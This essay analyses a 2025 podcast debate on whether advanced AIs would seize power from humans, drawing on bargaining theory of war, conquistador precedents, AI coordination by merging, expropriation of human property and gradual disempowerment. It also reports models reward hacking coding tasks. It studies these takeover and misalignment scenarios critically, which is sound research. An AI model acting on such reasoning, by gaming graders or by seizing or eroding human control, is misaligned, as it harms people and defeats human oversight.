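# Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's argument that trade and law will keep AIs from seizing power

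## Before April 2025: why differing goals need not lead to war

On 17 April 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, released a three-hour conversation with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who forecast the economic effects of artificial intelligence. They discussed, among other things, whether AI systems that become far more capable than people would seize power from them, an old question in AI safety. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this less likely than many safety researchers do, because they expected AIs to develop within the human economy, benefit from its rules and have little reason to overthrow it. Erdil granted that AIs could seize power.

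Both men came from Epoch AI, a research organisation co-founded by Besiroglu in 2022 that measures and forecasts AI progress. With Matthew Barnett, a former colleague there, they had just started a company, Mechanize. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, said it would build simulated workplaces in which AIs learn to do jobs, with the aim of "the full automation of the economy". They put their potential market, the world's wages, at around $60 trillion a year. The launch angered some people who had taken Epoch for a neutral watchdog. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, quoted the head of the campaign group PauseAI US calling Besiroglu a traitor. Patel disclosed in his notes to the episode that he had invested in Mechanize, so he shared his guests' financial interest in automation, though he argued throughout the exchange on takeover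 that there was reason to worry.

Erdil and Besiroglu oppose an argument that goes roughly like this. Training shapes an AI's goals, rather than developers writing them by hand, so it may produce misalignment, meaning goals that differ from those the AI's makers or users intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if you have more resources and nobody can switch you off. Misaligned AIs that are strong enough therefore have a motive for takeover, meaning gaining control over humans by force, fraud or other unlawful means.

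### A slow, wide transition

Erdil told Patel that he expected AI to be able to do every job that a person can do remotely by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this about five years sooner. AI progress in 2026 has made 2045 look late. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025), published nine days after the episode, gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance of it within ten. Erdil's figure was not very firm, as he had said about 30 years in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, an Epoch podcast released on 28 March. In the same podcast, Barnett expected AI to have the abilities needed for explosive growth in 10 to 15 years.

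Erdil and Besiroglu's reasons for expecting a late date changed less than the date itself. Besiroglu counted the major abilities that AI had gained over the previous decade, such as game-playing, language and reasoning, and found about one for every thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training. He saw room for perhaps another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold increase before the cost became a sizable share of world output, and he thought AI still lacked several abilities, including coherence over long tasks. Erdil estimated that the world spends $20 trillion a year on wages for work that can be done remotely. He calculated that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run rate, but he expected its growth to slow well before then, as the revenue growth of internet companies did after 2000.

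Erdil and Besiroglu expect growth of 30% a year or more once automation is broad. By Erdil's rough estimate, a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, and a 1% increase in capital raises it by about 0.3%. At those rates, doubling the machines alone adds about 23% to output, doubling the workforce alone adds about 52%, and doubling both adds about 87%. Human workforces grow slowly, but a company can build more AI workers much as it builds more machines. A larger economy also does more research, which raises productivity further. Erdil compared living through such growth to living in China around 2000, though he was forecasting faster growth than China had then. He expected countries that allow wide use of AI to grow this way first and most of the world to follow.

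This forecast mainly rules out a software-only singularity, meaning very fast AI progress driven by AIs improving AI software, without matching growth in hardware or the wider economy. Besiroglu argued that better algorithms come from experiments, which need chips, and that this is why laboratories with many chips produce most of the important ideas. A huge staff of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon be limited by how few experiments it could run. Erdil gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. Both men admitted that the evidence was thin. Besiroglu also conceded to Patel that if AI of general human ability did arrive by 2027, the probability of a software-only singularity would be "quite high", because so little new hardware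 would exist by then that the advance must have come from software.

Much of the case against takeover depends on no single AI getting far ahead of the rest. In a software-only singularity, one laboratory's system could do so within months, and its goals would then matter a great deal. Erdil agreed that this would change the situation. If progress depends instead on chip factories, data and customers spread over many firms and countries, rivals should have comparable systems at about the same time. No single AI could then beat everyone else, and one that tried would need allies.

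### Barnett's argument from trade

Barnett argued in 2024 that people could live well alongside AIs even if the AIs had goals of their own. An AI may do what a person wants because it shares that person's values, or because it gets something it wants in return, and he thought such trade would often be enough. Strangers trade this way all the time, as when a restaurant cook makes lunch for a customer whose aims in life the cook need not share.

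His example was the paperclip maximiser, a common figure in AI safety writing whose only goal is more paperclips. An employer could pay it a wage, and it could do the job well and spend the money on paperclips. A far more capable AI would earn far more, and could gather wealth legally and pursue its odd goals without a coup.

A coup is dangerous for those who attempt it, because it may fail and they may then be punished or killed. Even planning one is risky, since each ally the plotters recruit may expose them. War also destroys resources that both sides could have used. Barnett accepted that a war between humans and AIs was plausible, but denied that we should expect one by default.

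This argument assumes that the AI is risk-averse. In their March podcast, Erdil told Barnett that an AI might care about the logarithm of the number of paperclips. Such an AI would value each tenfold increase equally, so it would not risk a comfortable position for a chance at everything. An AI that loved risk would do extreme things even for goals that people approve of. Erdil thought that attitudes to risk mattered more than the content of an AI's values. He acknowledged that he did not know of anyone who had studied whether AIs are in fact risk-averse, which leaves a gap in the argument.

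Barnett and Erdil also complained that people who predict war with AIs ignore what social scientists have learned about war. Groups with different aims are common, but they rarely fight. Barnett said that wars usually happen because the sides can't make credible promises or won't bargain over something they hold sacred, such as national territory. Erdil added disagreement about who would win as another cause. He also suggested that aligning AIs with people might do harm, because it could pass on human nationalism and overconfidence. Besiroglu later made the same appeal to the study of war in the conversation with Patel, crediting Barnett.

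### The bargaining model of war

The idea has a standard mathematical form. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), an article about wars between states, the political scientist James Fearon begins with two people who must divide $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so a fight is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to either one. Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

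In general, suppose side A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war costs A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>, each measured as a fraction of everything in dispute. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both sides do better than they would by fighting under any negotiated settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Because war always costs something, such a settlement always exists, however unequal the two sides are and however much their aims differ. Fearon assumed only that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the parties can divide what they are disputing.

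The same calculation applies with AIs in the place of A. If they would win with probability 0.9 and each side would lose 5% of the total by fighting, whoever won, war is worth 85% to the AIs and 5% to the humans. Any split that gives humans between 5% and 15% is better than war for both. If the AIs would win with probability 0.99 and lose 1% by fighting, they can expect 98% from war, so humans can get at most 2%. In general, the most humans can get is their own chance of winning plus whatever the AIs would lose by fighting. As humans' chance of winning approaches zero, their share depends on how much they can make the AIs lose in a war.

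So the model predicts a peace that both sides prefer to war, but that peace could still be a bad one. If humans own 60% of everything when AIs come to have their 0.9 chance of victory, AIs that could get 85% by fighting have no reason to settle for 40%. A peaceful settlement within the range would take 45 to 55 of humans' 60 percentage points.

Barnett and Erdil picture AIs as closely integrated into the human economy, which would raise the costs of war. If war wrecked supply chains that the AIs relied on, so that they lost 30% instead of 5%, the ceiling on the human share would rise from 15% to 40% at the same odds of victory. Fearon also measures these costs relative to the value of what victory would bring, so even small losses count as large costs when the stronger side would gain little that it wants.

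Fearon wanted to explain why wars happen at all if a settlement always exists. He found two explanations that hold for rational parties. Each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not, and have reason to lie about them. Or one side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the bargain.

### Goldstein's reply

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein accepted the model and argued that both of these failures are especially likely between humans and AIs. An online exchange involving Barnett partly prompted the paper. Goldstein limited his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power. If the gap were much wider, the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting, and he thought bargaining theory would be no more useful than it is when a person treads on an ant-hill. This is a serious restriction, because people worry most about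 the far stronger AIs.

An information failure occurs when the two sides disagree about who would win. For example, the AIs might put their chance of victory at 90% while the humans put their own at 50%. If war would still take 5% of the total from each side, the AIs will accept no less than 85% and the humans no less than 45%. Those demands add up to 130%, so no split can satisfy both. Goldstein cited the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, as a human case of an attacker overrating its chances.

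He saw many reasons to expect such errors with AIs. Scores on tests of AI ability do not translate into odds in a war. There would be no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and people who think of AIs as tools may assume they would win. Each side would also gain by bluffing. A slow transition should help somewhat, since AIs that had worked among people for decades would have left a long record of what they can do, but a record of their work would be a poor guide to how they would fight.

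The same unfamiliarity could make a war harder to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's civilians, partly because both have civilians to lose. AIs might have none, and their data centres might be in the middle of human cities. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing, so it has no reason to hold back if it expects the other not to. For both to hold back, they need a limit that they recognise without having to discuss it, and he doubted that humans and AIs would share many.

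His other main worry is the commitment problem, which arises when a party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it has grown stronger. AIs improve with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and they may come to improve one another. Suppose that humans and AIs are evenly matched this year and that war would cost each side 5%, but that from next year the AIs would win with probability 0.99 at a cost to themselves of 1%. Suppose too that a war now would settle how output is divided for ten years. Fighting now would be worth 4.5 years' output to the humans (45% of ten years' output). An equal split every year would give each side five years' worth, but nothing would hold the AIs to it next year. The AIs could then expect 98% from war, so humans could get at most 2% a year. Even if the AIs handed over everything this year, humans could count on only 1 + 9 × 0.02, or 1.18 years'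 worth. Humans would therefore do better to attack at once, and AIs that foresee this may attack first.

Goldstein cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of such a preventive attack. Some bargains make the problem worse because they shift power. An agreement that let people keep an off switch would weaken the AIs in every later negotiation, while one that removed the switch would weaken the people. Goldstein proposed limiting the growth of AI capabilities. Like Barnett, he also favoured more trade between humans and AIs, which would give both sides more to lose.

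Much then depends on how fast power shifts. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down into war, and Goldstein noted that rational parties may still manage to settle when power shifts continuously. If the AIs' chance of victory in the example rose by only a percentage point or two a year, they could compensate humans for each year's loss with a concession that year. The economic forecast helps the case against war most by predicting a slow transition, but Erdil's transition is slow only until automation becomes broad. An economy growing 30% a year doubles in under three years and grows tenfold in about nine. If AIs account for most of that growth, the balance of power could tip within a decade without any software-only singularity.

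## April 2025: why AIs would not unite to take over, and Dwarkesh Patel's objections

About an hour and a half into the conversation, Patel asked his guests a question from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had recently been on the podcast. Kokotajlo wanted to know when AIs and their robots would have more physical power than humans, because humans might lose control from then on. He cared little whether AIs would invent exotic machines such as nanobots.

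### Whether AIs would have an economy of their own

Erdil saw no reason to imagine an AI economy separate from the human one. He suspected that Kokotajlo imagined one because Kokotajlo expected a software-only singularity. Besiroglu said that AIs would do much better to use existing supply chains and markets than to "set up shop on some island somewhere". Erdil added that the minimum AIs would need to build to sustain themselves differs from what they would build to grow efficiently. For instance, they might be able to run a small chip industry of their own, but buying from established manufacturers would be cheaper.

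Patel replied that conquerors have often used the economies they conquered. The Spanish relied on native labour to mine silver in the Americas. The East India Company, the British trading firm that came to rule much of India, had few Britons relative to the number of Indians it governed. AIs could likewise order components from Alibaba and still outgrow everyone else until they could take over the government.

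Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, had set out much of this history. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and faced an empire of several million people. Two years later, he made his final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as largely diplomatic, with a small force winning a battle, gaining allies and using them in the next one. In his 2020 post, he imagined people with AI advisers defeating other people, and the advisers becoming the real rulers. If takeover worked this way, close ties to the human economy would help an ambitious AI by giving it human allies.

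Barnett was among the readers who objected that disease was a large part of why the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He pointed out that the Portuguese commander Afonso seized ports around the Indian Ocean without the help of disease. In reply to a reader, Kokotajlo allowed that disease might have helped the Spanish betray their allies after the capital fell. This concession matters because that betrayal is the part of the story most like AIs turning on their human trading partners. He also wrote that his cases don't prove anything about AI.

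The examples do show that people can be economically indispensable and still lose power. The Spanish needed native miners but could force them to work. Integration protects humans better if AIs need work that they can't easily force humans to do, but Erdil expects AIs to do the vast majority of the work eventually. By then, a break with humans would disrupt far fewer supply chains.

### What AIs would gain by seizing the rest

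Erdil accepted that AIs would come to drive most of the economy and be much more powerful than humans. If they somehow coordinated to take over, he said, "they could probably do it". But he did not think we can predict what an actor will do from its power alone. The United States could invade North Sentinel Island, home to a small isolated tribe in the Bay of Bengal, and could easily invade Guatemala, but it does neither because it would gain little.

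Guatemala is an awkward example, because the United States helped overthrow its government in 1954 without sending its own army. A reader of Kokotajlo's post had asked why takeovers are so rare today and suggested, among other reasons, that they bring little profit, that leading nations might punish the attacker, and that some takeovers are too quiet to notice. Fear of punishment would restrain AIs less if they were already stronger than every human government, because only other AIs could then punish them.

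Patel agreed that AIs might not think the Earth worth conquering, because most of the resources they could use are in space. Erdil thought a more basic reason was that AIs would start as a small part of the workforce and grow within norms and rules that help everyone coordinate, and they would lose something by undermining those rules. He granted that AIs would probably be better off if they could "just take" what humans had, but he thought the gain would be fairly small once they were already getting almost all the income.

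Erdil gave no figures, but a simple calculation shows what his argument requires. Suppose that humans receive a share *h* of the world's income and AIs receive the rest, 1 − *h*. By seizing everything, the AIs gain *h*. If breaking the norms costs them a fraction *c* of the income they already have, they lose *c*(1 − *h*). Seizure therefore does not pay when

*c* > *h*/(1 − *h*).

If humans have 5% of the income, the threshold is about 5.3%. For every 100 units of world income, the AIs have 95. They would gain 5 by expropriation (taking property without the owners' consent or fair payment), but would lose 5.7 if their own income fell by 6%. If humans have only 1%, a loss of just over 1% is enough to make seizure unprofitable.

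The threshold is much higher when humans still own a lot. It is 25% if humans have a fifth of the income and 100% if they have half, meaning the AIs would have to lose everything they earn before seizure stopped being profitable. So Erdil's argument works best when humans have little left to take, and worst if AIs become strong enough to win while humans are still rich. This is one reason the East India Company is a harder case for him than Sentinel Island. While it was only a trader, the Company received a small part of India's income and had much to gain by ruling. Patel said it could have gone on trading with the Mughals, India's ruling dynasty, but took over anyway. Erdil agreed that it had begun by trading and did not pursue the subject.

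The result also depends on how long the losses last. If humans have 5% and the disruption lasts ten years, AIs that care equally about each of the next hundred years would still gain from seizure unless they lost more than about 53% of their income in each of those ten years. The risk of failure makes seizure less attractive. AIs that already have 95 units out of 100, and would lose them all if they failed, need a better than 95% chance of success to gain on average, even if breaking the norms causes them no losses.

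All this assumes that AIs keep what they earn. If the income goes to their owners instead, AIs have nothing of their own to lose, however productive they are. In the 2026 AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi argued that people should give AIs property rights so that AIs come to rely on the same system that protects human owners.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, asked why AIs that controlled the economy would not take the rest anyway. His question concerns the size of *c*. Erdil's argument depends on the theft of human property damaging rules that AIs use among themselves. If AIs could take property only from humans and keep honouring one another's contracts, *c* might be close to zero, in which case they would gain by taking even a very small human share. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's website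 for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the similar point that animals have only the protections people choose to give them, even though people have elaborate laws about property.

Assadi replied in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs inside the property system would worry about who would be next. He cited Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who first supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it went after members of his congregation. AIs have some reason to worry, because a newer model may soon make today's best one obsolete. But breaking the rules with one group does not always lead to breaking them with others. The Spanish broke their treaties with native allies but kept enforcing contracts among themselves. AIs might find it just as easy to break the rules with humans while keeping them with each other.

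The line would be harder to maintain if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies and relied on the same courts, because AIs could not then expropriate humans without undoing many of their own claims. In that case *c* could be well above zero. Nobody in the exchange estimated *c*, and since the threshold is only a few per cent when the human share is small, *c* could be above or below it.

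Mowshowitz also asked why AIs would preserve the public goods that humans need to survive. Even if AIs stole nothing, humans could die if the air or the farmland went bad. If keeping the Earth fit for humans cost AIs 3% of world income, on top of the 5% that humans receive, AIs that got rid of both expenses would gain 8% of world income, and the threshold for *c* would rise from 5.3% to 8.4%. Neglecting these public goods might not break any rule that AIs depend on, in which case *c* would give no protection.

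### Whether AIs would act as one

Patel returned to the East India Company and asked why AIs would be more like a superpower that ignores a small island than like a trading company that became a conqueror. He also asked whether AIs would take over if they had totally different values and made up most of the economy. "I still don't know," Erdil said. He doubted whether "all AI" is a natural class, a group whose members have a reason to act together. He suggested that young people could presumably overpower the old, yet they do not unite to do so.

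The comparison is weak because young people expect to grow old, and so have reason to support rules that will protect them later, whereas no AI expects to become human. On Assadi's argument, AIs have a partial substitute for that reason if they expect to become obsolete and want the rules to protect them when they do.

Patel accepted that people misuse arguments about classes, as when Marxists ask why one class does not rise up against another. But he said conquerors need not be united. Cortés had gone to Mexico illegally, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men to guard the captive Aztec emperor, marched to the coast, defeated the other Spaniards and added the survivors to his army. Kokotajlo noted that Francisco Pizarro fought a civil war against fellow conquistadors during his conquest of Peru.

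So rivalry between AIs would not be enough to keep humans safe. Some AIs would have to side with humans and keep siding with them after their rivals had lost. According to a reader's comment on Kokotajlo's talk, the Tlaxcalans, who fought beside Cortés, got better treatment afterwards than other native peoples. They still came under Spanish rule.

Patel also argued that AIs differ from young people, or any other human class, because they are copies of one another, so they should find it easier to deal with each other than with humans. Whether this makes them allies depends on their goals. Two copies of a chess program compete when they play each other because each one's goal is its own victory. Copies that shared the goal of making the same change in the world would have no such conflict. An economy run by a few widely copied models could therefore contain millions of competing workers or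 one very large faction, depending on the goals that training gave them.

Besiroglu thought that people who worry about this make the mistake of comparing future AIs with a human world that has done little to adapt. If AIs were bad at communicating and trading with humans, he argued, both sides would lose money, and the AIs would have an "enormous incentive" to improve. This is a fair reason to expect that dealing with humans would get easier, but it doesn't show that it would become as easy as dealing with another copy, and Patel's argument was about that difference.

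Erdil himself had once thought AI coordination very dangerous. Soon after Epoch's founding in 2022, he and Ronny Fernandez discussed a post by the researcher Katja Grace. Grace had pointed out that the usual argument for AI risk also seems to prove that corporations are a grave threat. Erdil answered that we can live with corporations because they coordinate so badly, even internally. He expected AIs with different goals to coordinate far more easily than humans can, and called this the big problem that Grace had left out.

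He imagined two AIs replacing themselves with a new one that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals, say 60% one and 40% the other. Wei Dai described the same kind of merger in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Fernandez objected that large neural networks may not understand their own workings well enough to prove to each other that they will keep such a deal. Erdil agreed that this would defeat the simplest version, but suggested that the AIs might instead train a successor they both trusted and then cease to exist, since an AI that knew how its makers had trained it could repeat the process. Fernandez doubted that AIs would find it any easier than humans do to give a new AI the right goals.

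A merger of this kind would solve the commitment problem between the two AIs, because neither would exist afterward to break the bargain. Humans could not merge this way, so their bargains with AIs would remain as hard to enforce as before. Patel later made a less detailed version of this argument when he discussed transaction costs. Erdil did not mention his earlier view in the exchange on takeover. His two positions are compatible if the earlier one is about what AIs could do and the later one is about whether they would choose to side with each other against humans. Still, if merging is easy, AIs could become a natural class even if they did not start as one.

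Other things Erdil told Patel also point towards easy coordination. He said that, apart from the overall effect on growth, the biggest advantage of AI workers for a company would probably be that it could copy them. He thought companies might no longer have the problem of workers whose interests differ from their employer's, since they could train AIs to have the preferences they wanted. He said this might weaken one of the usual arguments against central planning, although he still guessed that planning would not be the best system. AIs trained this way would work together very well on whatever goals they were given, but if the training went wrong, every copy would have the same fault.

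### How AIs behave today

Erdil conceded to Patel that a takeover was possible, but thought many arguments counted against it. He said "probably actually the biggest one" was AIs' own preferences, and asked Patel to look at existing systems and imagine them seizing power. He thought people discount this evidence because they assume that AIs will become misaligned once they are superintelligent and under enough optimisation pressure, meaning training that pushes them very hard towards some measured target. He did not see the evidence for that assumption.

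The arguments about trade and norms allow for AIs whose goals differ from humans'. Erdil's biggest argument is instead that the goals will probably not differ in the dangerous way. If he is right, humans may not need the protection of *c*. Otherwise, they have to rely on arguments that he ranked lower, and he had just told Patel that he did not know the answer on those.

Patel agreed that there was some evidence that current AIs were "good boys", and Erdil said there was more than some. Patel then brought up a recent OpenAI paper on reward hacking, which is when an AI exploits a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. He said that models given a coding problem would write in their reasoning that they should hack it, and then work out how. Erdil compared them to school pupils taking a test with the answer key printed on the back. Patel pointed out that the people Erdil was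 comparing AIs to include Cortés and the East India Company, and Erdil replied, "Sure."

The comparison with pupils is partly reasonable, since cheating on a coding task, like copying answers at school, does not show a wish to seize power. But the developers wanted working code, and training produced a model that sometimes pursues the score instead. This is misalignment on a small scale, and Patel's example shows that it can arise without superintelligence. In his review, Mowshowitz rejected the "good boys" remark outright and pointed to the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model released around the time of the episode, but he did not elaborate.

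In the conversation with Fernandez, Erdil had argued against trusting good behaviour of this kind, because a system can behave well in almost every situation its developers test and still fail badly in a rare one. Developers can wait for a bad result and correct it when mistakes do little harm, as with a program that draws faces, but good average behaviour does not limit the damage when a single mistake could be catastrophic. He added that training on human approval rewards an AI for looking good to people, which is not always the same as being good. He still expected most failures to fall well short of extinction, and said he was less worried than Grace, who by his account put the chance of disaster at about 8%.

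His argument to Patel did not rebut this older one, because almost all the behaviour of present AIs comes from situations in which they could not have taken over. A few minutes later he criticised people who expect an AI's values to stay fixed for millions of years. He said values may drift, for instance because they stop working well in a changed environment. The pleasant preferences of today's AIs could drift for the same reason.

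## From April 2025: whether property and law would protect a shrinking human share

Besiroglu did not think that AIs with a lot to gain from dominating humans would have to fight for it. He told Patel that he expected a negotiated settlement because a war would be inefficient. Patel asked what he was comparing the settlement with. Patel said that China's bargain with Britain in the Opium Wars may have been better for China than fighting the British Empire, but it was worse than never having dealt with the British at all.

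China fought Britain and lost. The 1842 treaty that ended the first Opium War gave Britain Hong Kong and opened five Chinese ports to British merchants. The war was therefore partly the result of a government misjudging its enemy, which Besiroglu listed among the real causes of war. Patel's comparison still holds for the terms of a settlement. A settlement only has to be better than war, so a side facing a much stronger enemy may accept very bad terms.

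Patel said that Besiroglu had a good argument against humans attacking data centres with spears and machetes, but none against humans seeing that they were outmatched and accepting "meager concessions". Besiroglu replied that a peaceful transition worried him much less. He said AIs might come to decide what happens in the world while people gained access to a far larger economy and better technology. The 1842 treaty gave China few such benefits, so his answer depends on how much of the growth would reach humans.

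The bargaining model gives some reason for doubt, because the most that humans who cannot win could get is limited by the losses they could inflict on the AIs. One critic of Barnett's version of the argument accepted that AIs would rather bargain than fight, but still expected the bargain to leave people worse off than they are now. Spreading a pathogen or ruining the food supply would probably take far fewer resources than supporting billions of people for decades. Humans could threaten to destroy things the AIs valued, but even all the world's nuclear weapons might not do enough damage to AIs that had already spread too widely for anyone to switch off.

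### Whether losing control would be a loss

Erdil thought that people who fear losing control of the future should be more specific about what they fear. If they want biological humans to make all the important decisions forever, AI is a problem for them, but so are other things. He would be surprised if, even without AI, humans like us with a recognisable culture were still in charge in a million years. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that many fears about AI are really fears of fast change.

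Patel answered that AI might change the world in a different direction as well as faster. Erdil said he had never seen a good argument for that. Besiroglu added that faster human change would also destroy things people care about, since patient savers and people who tolerate risk would gain influence. This is true, but those people would still be human, and most of them would presumably want to preserve what humans need to live, such as breathable air.

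Erdil and Besiroglu also doubted value lock-in, the idea that whoever controls the first very powerful AI could fix its values for millions of years. Erdil said that nothing like it had ever happened. Besiroglu pointed out that digital information doesn't last well, as dead web links show. That is weak evidence, because links die when nobody maintains them, and an AI that wanted to keep its values would work to preserve them. Patel made a better case for lock-in, suggesting that technology drives cultural change, so values might settle down once there is little left to invent. Besiroglu agreed that some things might then become fixed, but doubted that anyone today could predictably improve the result, any more than a person in the 1500s could have planned for our world.

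They tested this on the end of slavery, which Patel credited to the British abolitionists. Erdil thought that industrial economies had made slavery inefficient, and noted that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel replied that perhaps a fifth of the people under Roman rule were slaves, and that a historian he had interviewed attributed this to how developed the Roman economy was. Erdil also said that growing wealth had let people act on a preference for equality they had always had. Patel said that, in that case, the values AIs have when they become rich matter all the more.

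Erdil still recommended training present AIs to dislike suffering and building institutions that could step in later. But he thought the values of any period depend mostly on what works in its economy. This is a problem for his own side, because if AIs' values drift towards whatever is useful to them, they will respect human property only as long as doing so is useful.

### A small share of a much larger economy

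When Patel asked why Mechanize wanted to automate work as fast as possible, Erdil said that people would benefit. He thought wages would probably rise at first, because AIs would do part of a job and make the rest of it more valuable. Eventually wages would fall, since no employer will pay a person much more than it costs to run an AI that does the same work. He expected that by then humans would own enormous amounts of capital, and that even people without any would be much better off than today. He thought the improvement would probably be greater than that between 1800 and now.

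People could get richer even as their share of income shrinks. Suppose all of today's world income goes to humans. If the economy grows a thousandfold, which takes about 26 years at 30% a year, and the human share falls to 1%, humans receive ten times what they earn now. At that growth rate, human income rises in any year in which the share shrinks by less than about 23%, because 1.30 × 0.77 is roughly 1. After thousandfold growth, a share of 0.1% would leave human income unchanged. Barnett and his critic discussed a share of only 0.01%, which would leave people in this economy with a tenth of what they earn now.

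All of this assumes that someone enforces humans' claims. It also leaves out how humans divide the 10. If 10% of people own 90% of the capital, the other 90% have 1 between them, and those with no capital have nothing. A tenth of human income would be enough to give every person today's average income, but a government would have to be willing and able to collect it, and Erdil did not say how that would happen.

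Land is a further difficulty because growth does not produce more of it. Suppose land rents take 5% of world income now and later. In the larger economy they come to 50, five times everything humans earn. Housing today's population at Bangladesh's population density would take about 4% of the world's land, which at average rents would cost 2, or a fifth of human income. Farms cover about a third of the world's land, and renting that much would cost about 17, more than humans earn.

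People who still owned their land would collect those rents themselves, so a human share of 1% implies that humans have sold or lost at least four fifths of their land by value. AIs could bring this about legally, by outbidding farmers for fields and covering them with solar panels. Better farming would reduce how much land people need, and AIs may eventually find most of their resources in space, as Patel suggested. But they would have to start on Earth, and a fast-growing AI would want land and energy most in those early years, when the economy was still too small for 1% of it to support everyone.

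Erdil was in a hurry because he thought each year of delay might mean that 100 million people now alive die who would otherwise have lived. Barnett has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, if transformative AI arrives this century. Five per cent of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, so on these two figures a four-year delay that removed the risk would save as many lives as it lost. Erdil doubted that a delay would remove the risk, because he thought researchers learn to align AIs mainly by working with larger ones.

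### Gradual disempowerment

Mowshowitz quoted the AI researcher Jan Kulveit's complaint that Mechanize wanted to automate the whole economy without any sensible answer to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit considered this about as wise as building superintelligence with no plan for alignment. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AIs replace them in work and institutions, without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) had described this process less than three months before the podcast.

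People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot run without them. A government that needs workers to pay taxes has to keep them reasonably healthy and content, whatever its leaders want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AIs weaken both kinds of influence as they replace human labour and thought. In the illustration above, people are ten times richer but make up only 1% of the market, so few companies would have much reason to design anything for them. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that people can lose influence this way without any AI wanting power.

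*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the result to states that live on oil. A government funded by AI capital, like one funded by oil, needs its citizens' work less and so has less reason to look after them. The paper says that most citizens of its example countries, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has made many citizens comfortable, though they cannot vote their rulers out. Their situation is close to the future Besiroglu said he could accept, but Venezuela shows that people in such a state can't count on being comfortable.

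*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, answers that governments can redistribute income to people who lose their jobs, and that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But the right to vote may give people little power if officials no longer depend on voters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. It does not treat all delegation as a loss, since people routinely hand over decisions and keep ways of taking them back. Disempowerment becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to regain control, which could happen after a peaceful transition as well as a violent one.

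*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose their power. The objection is fair for the early stages, when voters losing their jobs could still elect a government that stops AI progress. It applies equally to Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast, because stopping AI progress would also stop the growth that was supposed to make a small share valuable.

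### Whether AIs would respect human property

Humans can live on capital only if AIs keep respecting human property rights after people have lost most of their other influence. Mowshowitz expected that the capital would "evaporate" or that AIs would take it. He wrote that property has never been secure in the long run, and he thought it would be even less secure for humans whom AIs had overwhelmed.

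Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine a city whose laws give most of the property, and all the big decisions, to mice. It would be surprising if the human residents kept those laws, even though nobody could say when or how they would change them. AIs that ignored human ownership would not have to distrust one another either. If you see a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you don't conclude that he will rob his neighbours. AIs might also be able to check each other's honesty directly by inspecting each other's minds, and would then have less need to judge by reputation.

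Assadi has the most developed answer. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win any civil war that followed. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because taking everything would destroy trust in property everywhere. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and seized peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921, the economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated within a few years. Assadi argues that the same incentive would protect humans even if their labour were worthless and they lived entirely on what they owned.

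His examples support part of this. Alaska is one of 50 similar states, so people in the others can easily imagine being next, whereas an AI may see little resemblance between itself and a human. The Bolsheviks attacked private property in general, during a civil war, so their failure is weak evidence of what happens when a strong group robs only a weak one.

Assadi himself discusses a closer case, the expulsion of the Cherokees and other tribes from their lands under President Andrew Jackson. The United States had made treaties with them, and Assadi argues that breaking these treaties hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars against them got worse. But white Americans kept trusting one another's title deeds. The broken treaties mainly damaged dealings with the group that the government had cheated, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict.

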